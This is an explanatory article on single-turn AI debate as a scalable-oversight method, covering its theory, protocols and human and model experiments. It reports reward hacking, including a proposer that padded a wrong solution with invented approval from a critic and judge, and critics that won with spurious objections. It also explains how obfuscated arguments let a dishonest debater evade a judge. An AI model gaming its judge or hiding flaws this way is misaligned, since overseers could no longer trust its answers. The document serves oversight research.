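# Single-turn AI debate: the domains where it is expected to work, and the evidence for and against

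## How single-turn debate works

Single-turn AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. One model gives an answer, a second model makes a single argument against it, and a judge reads both and decides whether to accept the answer. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and may know far less about the subject than the two models. AI safety researchers study it as a form of scalable oversight, which covers techniques that let a weaker supervisor oversee a stronger system.

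The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which starts from the limits of human supervision. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a machine can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still recognise when they are done well. There are also tasks that people can neither do nor assess, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. On these tasks, a supervisor who rewards whatever looks good will also reward convincing errors.

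"AI safety via debate" proposed using a second AI system to find flaws in the first one's answer. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The method depends on a claim that the paper left for experiments to test, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

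"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, recommends Alaska, and the judge cannot tell whether somewhere better exists. Bob, the second, says Bali. If the judge can rank any two destinations, this one reply is enough, because Alice can win only by naming the best destination. Otherwise Bob could name a better one. A formal version of this argument describes the class of questions that a limited judge can settle after one reply. But if Alice may speak again, she can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Single-turn debate ends after Bob's first reply, so the judge would rule without hearing about passports. Researchers call a further turn, in which the first agent answers the criticism, a rebuttal.

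### One question from start to finish

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, printed several complete debates between Google models about competition mathematics. In one of them the problem concerns three positive numbers x, y and z for which

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8,

and asks for the smallest possible value of the product of the two brackets.

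The proposer, the model that gives the answer under dispute, called the first bracket E. The second is then 8 − E, and the product E(8 − E) is largest at E = 4 and falls on either side, so the answer depends on how far E can be from 4. The three fractions in the first bracket multiply to 1, so they are the roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0. If a cubic has three real roots, its derivative also has real roots, which here requires E to be at least (√105 − 3)/2, about 3.62. The proposer assumed that E reaches this bound, substituted it into the product and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86.

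The critic, the model that examines the answer, was limited to 100 words. It wrote that at this value of E the cubic has only one real root, so no three positive numbers produce it and the final answer depends on an impossible case.

The judge, a smaller model, checked the objection. At the bound, the cubic could have three real roots only if all three equalled E/3. Their product would then force E to equal 3, but E is about 3.62, so the critic was right. The judge also tried several ways to find the true minimum, without success, and ruled against the proposer because of the flawed step. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. The proposer's answer was off by less than one per cent, so a rough numerical check would hardly have raised suspicion.

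The critic showed the judge where to look, but the judge still did the checking. This matters because a critic can also be wrong. In another debate from the same experiments, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of mishandling the case where one term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

In these debates, the judge rules on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. A judge who accepts the critic's point may therefore still have to solve the problem alone to be sure. Kenton and colleagues list this among the reasons debate may help less in practice than in theory.

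### Two designs under one name

The mathematics example follows what might be called an answer-and-critique design, in which one model answers freely, another criticises that answer once, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the design as "answer, critique, judge".

Researchers also use the name "single-turn debate" for a design in which the experimenter assigns the sides. The experimenter takes a question with two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and gives each debater one to defend. Each debater argues once, and the judge picks an answer. The 2026 experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses similar instructions, with a prompt that forbids debaters to concede or abandon their statement, but its debates run for three rounds.

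The assigned-sides design follows the 2018 proposal except that agents can't choose what they argue for. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose, and allowed both to argue for the same thing, so that nobody would earn a reward simply for defending a falsehood. But in their own small experiment with images of handwritten digits, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and agents trained to play well should learn it. Assigning sides therefore tests whether truth has the advantage.

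The judge's task also differs between the two designs. With assigned sides, exactly one of the two answers is right, so a judge guessing at random is correct 50 per cent of the time, and accepting the wrong answer is the same mistake as rejecting the right one. In the answer-and-critique design, the starting odds are the proposer's own success rate, which may be 20 per cent or 90, and the judge can either accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The designs also differ in what each debater has read. If the assigned debaters write at the same time, neither can respond to the other, and their arguments may not address the same points. A critic always reads the answer first. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the paper of the same name, regard this as a clear advantage for the critic, since the proposer must write something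 that withstands an objection it has not yet seen.

For these reasons, a result from one design is weak evidence about the other. If readers given two opposed essays choose no better than readers given none, pointing out one false step in one solution might still have helped them, since neither essay had to do that. Conversely, a judge who does well at choosing between a true and a false answer shown side by side may still accept a wrong answer presented alone if the critic misses the error.

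### Debate at the moment of judging, and debate as training

Debate can help a person decide whether to rely on a particular answer. The critic writes an objection to that answer, and the procedure runs each time someone needs a verdict. But the 2018 proposal was mainly about training, where the verdict becomes a reward used to train both the proposer and the critic to win more often. After training, the debate is no longer needed. Irving and colleagues noted that it is then enough to stop once the agents have stated their answers, and in the design that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, only the proposer's first answer is used.

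In the Google DeepMind team's version, the judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, then casts eight independent votes. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge never changes. Without the critic, this would be ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI model's verdicts supply the reward.

In RLAIF, the judge makes mistakes, and training exploits them, so the model learns to give answers the judge accepts rather than correct ones. This is called judge hacking, a form of reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues show a case from late in a training run that had no critic. In the problem, a secretary always types the top letter of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the eighth has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible for the afternoon.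 The proposer answered 128, counting only which of the first seven letters might still be in the pile and assuming that the ninth would arrive next and be typed at once. But the ninth may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon, and the correct count is 704. The proposer added imagined remarks to its solution, from a critic who could find no flaw and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted it.

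A critic can also hack the judge with emphatic language or invented errors. A misleading critique directly harms someone using a debate to evaluate a single answer. In training, a critic that exaggerates may do less harm, because nobody will use its critiques afterwards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not it is true. They consider the protocol to be working correctly even if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's first answers are correct. However, they worry that if critics win by bluster, the judge may miss real flaws.

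When debate is used at the moment of judging, the natural measure is judge accuracy, or how often the verdict matches the truth. When debate is used for training, the natural measure is proposer accuracy, or how often the proposer's own answer is right, and whether that rate improves.

A less accurate judge can be more useful for training. In an invented example, a proposer answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. A judge who accepts every answer is 80 per cent accurate but useless for training, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward. A harsher judge who accepts 40 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones passes 32 right answers and one wrong one, and rejects 48 right and 19 wrong. This judge is only 51 per cent accurate, but right answers earn eight times the average reward of wrong ones, which gives the proposer an incentive to improve.

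This is why Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient in place of plain accuracy. Write TP and FP for the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN for the wrong and right answers that the judge rejects. The coefficient is

(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The harsh judge scores about 0.30. The formula is undefined for the judge who accepts everything, so that judge's score is 0 by convention.

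Measuring either accuracy requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers therefore work mostly with verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code with a set of tests. They withhold the answer key from the judge and use it afterwards to score the experiment. Debate is of little practical use on such tasks, since anyone who has the key can train a model on it directly. It is intended for fuzzy tasks, which have no automatic check, such as writing a research plan or summarizing a very long document. Some jobs have both verifiable and fuzzy parts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, whose program should pass its tests, which is verifiable, and be maintainable, which is fuzzy.

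### What to compare debate with

The simplest baseline is the same judge answering the question without help. If the judge reaches 75 per cent accuracy both with and without a debate, the debate has not improved accuracy. When the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot, experimenters also test the judge with the full text, as an upper reference point.

Consultancy is the other common baseline, in which a single model argues for one answer, the judge may question it, and no one argues for the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to work by Michael and colleagues in 2023. The setup resembles a person reading one chatbot's advice. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the consultant an answer, which is wrong half the time.

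Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time greatly affects how consultancy compares with debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge believes the consultant 90 per cent of the time when it defends the right answer and 70 per cent of the time when it defends the wrong one. With even assignment, the judge is correct in ½ × 90 + ½ × 30 = 60 per cent of cases. If the consultant instead defends the answer it thinks is right, and is right on nine questions in ten, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 per cent, provided the judge is as easy to persuade as before. A debate that brought the same judge to 75 per cent would therefore beat the assigned consultant by 15 points but lose by nine to the consultant that chooses its own answer.

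When the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, researchers call the setup open consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both open and assigned consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They conceded that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), an earlier comparison found that judges agreed more often with more capable consultants and became less accurate as a result, as one would expect when half of the persuasion supports wrong answers.

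There is still an argument for the even split, which imitates the worst situation a supervisor could face: the reward doesn't favour true answers over false ones, and the model is as likely to argue for either. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its answer, can by contrast score well because the consultant is usually right. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that open consultants convinced judges equally often whether the chosen answer was right or wrong, so the high score came almost entirely from the consultant's accuracy. When they added an opponent and let one debater choose its side, judges followed that debater less often, which made them slightly less accurate when its choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

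Open consultancy is still the fairer comparison for the answer-and-critique design, because it is the same design without the critic. In both, a model picks its own answer and defends it to the judge, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the critic.

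## The properties expected to make a domain suitable

The rules of single-turn debate, a game with two moves, show what a domain needs for debate to work there. The proposer gives an answer x to a question q, and the critic then gives a critique y. The judge's verdict H(q, x, y) is 1 if the judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. The proposer wants a 1 and the critic wants a 0. Because the critic moves last, a proposer that plays perfectly looks for an answer that the judge would accept whatever the critique, which is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y.

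For single-turn debate to reward truth, every wrong answer must be open to some critique that makes the judge reject it, or the proposer could win with a wrong answer. At least one right answer must also survive every critique, including false ones. Otherwise a proposer that answers truthfully would lose too, and training would not favor right answers over wrong ones.

### What one critique adds in theory

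Irving and colleagues asked how many more questions a limited judge can settle with the help of debate. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical program. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

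A judge working alone can settle only the questions it can solve itself, a class called P. If a proposer supplies the answer and the judge only has to check it, the judge can also settle questions in NP, such as a very large sudoku, which is hard to fill in but easy to check. Adding one critique extends the range to Σ₂P, the class of questions of the form "is there an answer to which no objection succeeds?"

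Suppose an engineer has a circuit with 50 on-off inputs and wants a smaller one that does the same job. The judge cannot check a proposed circuit without help, because the inputs have about a million billion possible settings. But if the proposed circuit is wrong, the critic can name one setting on which the two circuits differ, and the judge can run both. The critic cannot do this if the proposed circuit is right, because no such setting exists.

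When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the range reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. The proposer states how many primes there are below a million, and how many of these are below half a million. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong too. The critic says which, the proposer splits that half, and after about 20 rounds the two disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. If the debate stopped after the first critique, the judge would have to either trust the critic or test half a million numbers.

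Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is some polynomial-time judge under which perfect play gives the right answer. The proof uses a judge chosen to suit the problem, and that judge never makes mistakes. Human judges and language models do, and the 2018 paper describes these results as "analogies only". Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that more rounds of debate let a judge settle more problems. Still, the analogy is useful for choosing domains. One critique is enough when a single counterexample settles the question, but not when the critique itself is open to dispute.

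### Five conditions

A wrong answer loses only if it contains a flaw that can be explained in a short critique, the critic can find that flaw, and the judge can check it. A right answer wins only if the judge can reject false objections to it without hearing a reply. The people who run the debate also need some cases with known answers to tell whether these conditions hold.

Legal contracts often meet the condition that a flaw can be described briefly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract may run to hundreds of pages, but a critic can identify the clause and the comma in one sentence. An average reported without its working doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a proposer reports that the mean of a million numbers is 314, when it is really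 309. The critic can state the correct mean but has no faulty step to point to, so the judge would have to add up the million numbers to check which figure is right. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a statistic has to narrow down gradually, from the whole data set to a half and then a quarter, so it can't be short.

In software, a critic can often find the flaw in a claim. If a program crashes on certain inputs, a critic can run it on thousands of inputs until one fails. Factoring very large numbers is the opposite case. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of two primes, but no one is known to have found them. Suppose a proposer falsely claims that neither prime is below some enormous number X. A critic could refute this by naming the smaller prime, which the judge could confirm with one division, but no critic can find that prime.

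The critic also has to be about as capable as the proposer. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger proposer may be able to tell lies the critic cannot refute, and they suggest using the same model for both roles. The critic needs an advantage over the judge too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

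The judge's ability to check a flaw depends partly on what evidence the judge can see. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, two players saw an image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels that they revealed. A player could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify one. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When the players took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of the images. These games had more than one turn, but they show how much a judge can gain from evidence that neither side can fake. The judge has no such evidence about a coin toss that it did not see. If the proposer says heads, a critic who saw the coin can truthfully reply that it was tails, but the judge cannot tell which of them to believe.

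False objections do little damage when the judge can test them directly. If a critic wrongly claims that a function returns −1 when given zero, the judge can run the function and see that the claim is false. In the holiday question, the judge can't test the passport objection this way, and a proposer that rightly recommends Bali gets no chance to answer it. The proposer could have mentioned passports in its first answer, but only if it had foreseen that objection among possibly dozens of others. Irving and colleagues note more generally that "flaws could have their own flaws", which someone must point out to the judge.

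Competitive programming has plenty of known answers, because every problem comes with tests, but plans for a ten-year research programme have almost none. At most one plan will be carried out, so nobody will learn how the others would have gone, and a judge who regularly approves bad plans may never find out. Unlike the other conditions, which help debate work, having known answers only lets people detect when it fails, provided the cases with known answers resemble the ones without.

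### How many false objections debate can tolerate

Domains rarely meet the conditions in full, so in practice a critic helps only if it removes more errors than it causes.

Suppose a judge evaluates 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. Without a critic, the judge accepts 50 per cent of the wrong answers and 90 per cent of the right ones, so it accepts 20 wrong answers and rejects six right ones, for a total of 26 errors. If a critic states a real flaw in 60 per cent of the wrong answers, and the judge confirms 90 per cent of those flaws, the judge now rejects 20 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 10.8 of the 20 wrong answers it would have accepted.

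The critic may also raise false objections to the 54 right answers that the judge would have accepted. If these objections lead the judge to reject 5 per cent of those answers, debate adds 2.7 errors and still does much better than the judge alone. At 25 per cent, it adds 13.5 errors and does worse. The break-even point is 10.8 / 54, or 20 per cent.

| Right answers sunk by false objections | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total errors per 100 |
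|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 9.2 | 16.8 | 26 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 19.5 | 28.7 |

In general, let w be the share of answers that are wrong, and let a and b be the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge accepts unaided. Let f be the share of wrong answers in which the critic states a real flaw, c the share of those flaws that the judge confirms, and s the share of otherwise accepted right answers that false objections sink. Debate reduces errors when

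w·a·f·c > (1 − w)·b·s.

This condition is harder to satisfy when the proposer is better, so a critic that helps a mediocre proposer can make a good one's results worse. If only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong and nothing else changes, the critic removes 2.7 errors and puts 81 accepted right answers at risk, so the break-even point falls from 20 per cent to about 3.3 per cent.

The 10.8 is probably too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the critic finds flaws as easily in the wrong answers that fool the judge as in those the judge would have rejected anyway. But a flaw subtle enough to escape the judge is more likely to escape the critic too. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a critic who finds nothing will make the judge trust the answer more.

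When the verdicts serve as training rewards, training depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, and by this measure a critic can make more false objections and still help. Without a critic, the gap in this example is 40 percentage points. With a critic whose false objections make the judge reject 25 per cent of the right answers it would otherwise accept, the judge accepts 67.5 per cent of right answers and 23 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 44.5 points. The critic stops helping when its false objections remove 30 per cent of those right answers, instead of 20 per cent. Critics may not stay below any such limit once training rewards them for winning. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on mathematical reasoning in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

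### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Flaws are hardest for the critic to find in long answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to that word. They found no remedy when a dishonest debater built a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

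Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to describe how a debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. It then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it can't imply F, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time, and at every stage exactly one of the resulting claims is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

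A single critique cannot deal with this. The critic may know that F is false, but if it names one of the 1,024 claims, it will almost certainly pick a true one. It could instead say, correctly, that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 steps. In both cases the judge would see a long argument and an objection that doesn't point to a specific step. Long sound arguments will lose if the judge gives weight to such objections, and obfuscated arguments will win if it ignores them. Extra turns do not help, because a critic who is asked which half of the argument contains the error does not know.

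The critic can sometimes avoid the problem by attacking the conclusion instead of the argument. Suppose a proposer argues that a huge number is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic may be unable to find a factor, but a standard test can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding one. In the answer-and-critique design the judge rules on the answer, so this result is enough if the judge trusts the test. Barnes and Christiano doubted that an example of this kind would defeat a real debate. They were more worried about their physics problems, where, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

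That evidence is informal. When a reader asked under the post whether other experts had tried to find the errors in these arguments, the reply was "Not systematically". An honest debater's arguments also grew long, so a judge cannot treat length as a sign of dishonesty. Two honest argument trees that the team had less than half completed already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a claim for the honest side to win.

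Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would expose its errors, so the argument must be short, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many errors. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. Experts are often justifiably confident because of long experience, but could not write out their reasons as steps a layperson could verify. Fields that depend on this kind of judgement may be poor candidates for debate even when the experts are right.

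### Making the proposer write out every step

Theorists have proposed two main remedies. The first, doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023), prevents the problem by requiring the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. In the simplest protocol, which is close to single-turn debate, the critic then names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

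This solves the problem of the average. The proposer writes a running total after each of the million numbers instead of stating only their mean. If the final figure is wrong, at least one of the additions must be wrong. The critic adds up the numbers itself and names the first row with a wrong total, and the judge checks that one addition. If the proposer was right, every row is correct, so any row the critic names will pass.

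A domain is expected to suit single-turn debate if a flaw can be stated briefly and the judge can check it. A false objection then fails without a reply from the proposer, because the judge tests the disputed step directly. The critic can find a flaw by redoing the work, which takes about as much effort as the proposer spent. The method is "doubly efficient" because the judge does very little and the honest debater does not need vastly more computing power than the task requires. In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might have needed exponential computation.

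Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any polynomial-time computation, with a fixed number of questions to the human judge however long the computation is. The theorem requires that the judge can look up single steps without reading everything, and can question separate copies of the debaters that have not seen the rest of the exchange. They also extend the result to cases where the proposer has to come up with the solution and then justify it, as is usual in the answer-and-critique design.

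Many steps depend on judgement and have no single correct result. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, the proposer has to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so the proposer states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say three in four. If the critic disputes this, several people assess the study, and the proposer wins if about three-quarters of them call it flawed.

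This version works only if small errors in these probabilities cannot add up to a large error in the final result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how sensitive the result is to such errors, and the number of human judgements grows with the square of K. With the constants in the proof, the protocol calls for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step even when K is 1, which is far from practical.

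The proposer has the larger burden. A programmer under this protocol would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This may be impossible for some tasks, because a powerful AI system might reach correct conclusions by reasoning that no person could follow, however long the explanation. The theory also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list these assumptions as open problems, including what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

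### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol meant to avoid writing everything out. The proposer, called the prover, splits its claim into a few smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

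Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, and nine times in ten it picks a true claim, so the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimate will be off by only one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it cannot locate, whereas in the original form of debate the critic would have lost for failing to locate it.

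However, the estimator can also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument. The protocol therefore protects honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

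Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether most studies of a drug support it, when two-thirds of them do. The majority would disappear if a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, were flawed and no longer counted as support. If that quarter were chosen at random, each supporting study would have a 25 per cent chance of being flawed and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4.

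Long proofs do much worse, because every step has to be right. A proof of 1,024 steps can be halved ten times before reaching a single step, and each split has a ρ of 2, because an error in either half invalidates the proof. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument splits. For this proof the guarantee is 1/2,048, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in training. The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, such as a medical consensus, than to long chains of deduction. A single critique is also often weak in these cases, because showing that one study is flawed rarely changes the overall conclusion.

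When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues present as the safe way to fail. They also say that if the assumptions hold, the prover's average reward shows whether training has worked, which would partly make up for a lack of known answers. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor, which in their bound grows steeply with the number of claims in each round. With ten claims, one term is about a billion, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

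The July 2026 version of the theory corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability. The corrected definition uses the probability of each claim on its own, rather than its probability given the other claims. The protocol also takes many rounds, so even if the theorem is right, it does not show that one critique can overcome obfuscation.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with this protocol in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used the theory as it stood before the correction. They trained small versions of Llama, Meta's open language model, with one to eight billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, treating a stronger model's verdicts as the truth, and used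 reinforcement learning to train the prover to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative in the smallest model and close to zero in the larger ones. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator rated nearly all of them at about 50 per cent. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions do not hold under reinforcement learning. They think that even if a game rewards honesty at its equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, training may not reach that point.

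Guan and Hou write that the models settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements show that the prover hardly changed from the model they started with, so their results are weak evidence about what a well-trained prover would do. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch and not just to the size of the models, but acknowledge that small models and short debates probably contributed and that their results do not refute the theory. They did not build arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so their experiment does not show whether the protocol would resist them.

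## Reading comprehension when only the debaters see the text

Researchers have studied debate longest on questions about long stories. This looks like a favourable domain because the answer is in the story, and a debater who has read it can find the relevant passage and show it in a short quotation to a judge who has not. But conclusions about whether debate helps have changed several times since 2022. The experiments used human debaters or models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. The results are therefore better evidence about the setting than about what current models could do in it.

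Nearly all of these experiments use QuALITY, a question-answering dataset that Pang and colleagues released in 2021. Its stories are about 5,000 words long and are mostly science fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each question has four possible answers. Most readers who had 45 seconds to search the story got the hardest questions wrong, but most who could take their time got them right. For a debate, experimenters usually keep the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one debater to argue for each.

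### One argument for each answer

The most direct test of single-turn debate with people came from Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each writer read a story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three snippets copied from the text. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a right answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The final set has 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, and half of the arguments are for wrong answers.

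One question was what showed the humility of Si, a retiring space pilot. The right answer was that he did not expect people at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The writer defending this answer quoted his confusion when a girl recognised his space pin. The other writer argued that his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch showed his humility, and quoted a line in which he would have preferred something more tangible. Both writers quoted the story accurately.

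The judges were 194 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They had 90 seconds with the entire story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw both the snippets and the arguments. Judges with snippets could click on one to jump to its place in the text. Three people judged each question, and nobody judged the same question under two conditions. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for wrong answers that had fooled hurried readers, wrong answers that careful readers had rated the most tempting, and wrong answers that fit both descriptions.

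| What the judges saw | Wrong answer tempting on both counts | Fooled hurried readers only | Tempting to careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, and Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

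The evidence doesn't suggest that the time limit explains the result. The median judge who had the arguments finished in 57 seconds. In a pilot with a different group of judges, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. Judges who spent longer were also no more accurate.

In a survey of 91 of the judges, those who said they read the snippets did better than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Nearly a quarter said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, which is sensible when one argument in every pair is deceptive. The arguments still swayed judges, but for poor reasons. Judges picked an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more often for each extra snippet. Arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favouring length did not make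 judges more accurate.

The judges also had a strong alternative to the arguments, because they could read part of the story themselves. A person reading about 250 words a minute can get through some 375 words in 90 seconds, more than 7 per cent of a typical story, and can search for names and phrases from the question. The writers never saw each other's work, so neither could point out the other's mistakes. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was why the arguments failed to help, and did not regard their result as strong evidence against debate in general.

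### Adding counter-arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that suspicion in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. New writers read an existing argument and wrote a reply attacking it, with further snippets from the text. This comes closer to the answer-and-critique design. In one story, a machine carries captured humans to its masters. The first writer had inferred that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The second writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line where the machine says its masters want to question and examine the humans.

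This time the researchers kept only the 16 most accurate of 32 judges, who then had up to five minutes for each judgement. All of them could read the snippets and had limited time with the story, and the researchers compared judging with the arguments to judging without them. Judges could also abstain, which was the better choice for anyone less than 60 per cent sure under the first payment scheme and less than 75 per cent sure under the second.

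Under the first scheme, judges who had read the arguments and replies were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent, and they abstained on the rest. Judges who had only the snippets were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. Under the stricter scheme, judges with the arguments were right 64.7 per cent of the time and wrong 13.3 per cent, while judges without them were right 66.7 per cent of the time and wrong 13.7 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant. With a weak incentive to abstain, though, judges who read the arguments were more often confidently wrong.

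Bad writing probably doesn't explain the result. Two raters scored a sample of the arguments and replies from 1 to 10, and the average was above 7. They also rated the writing for right answers higher than the writing for wrong ones, but this advantage did not show up in the judges' verdicts. With only 16 judges, the experiment could still have missed a small effect in either direction. It does, however, rule out the lack of replies as the only reason single-turn debate had failed.

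### Hiding the story from the judge

The first clearly positive result came when researchers stopped showing the judge the story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its competitive debating team, to act as debaters and judges. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the debaters wrote, including short quotations that software had checked were exact. This is a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters are experts only because they have seen evidence the judge can't see.

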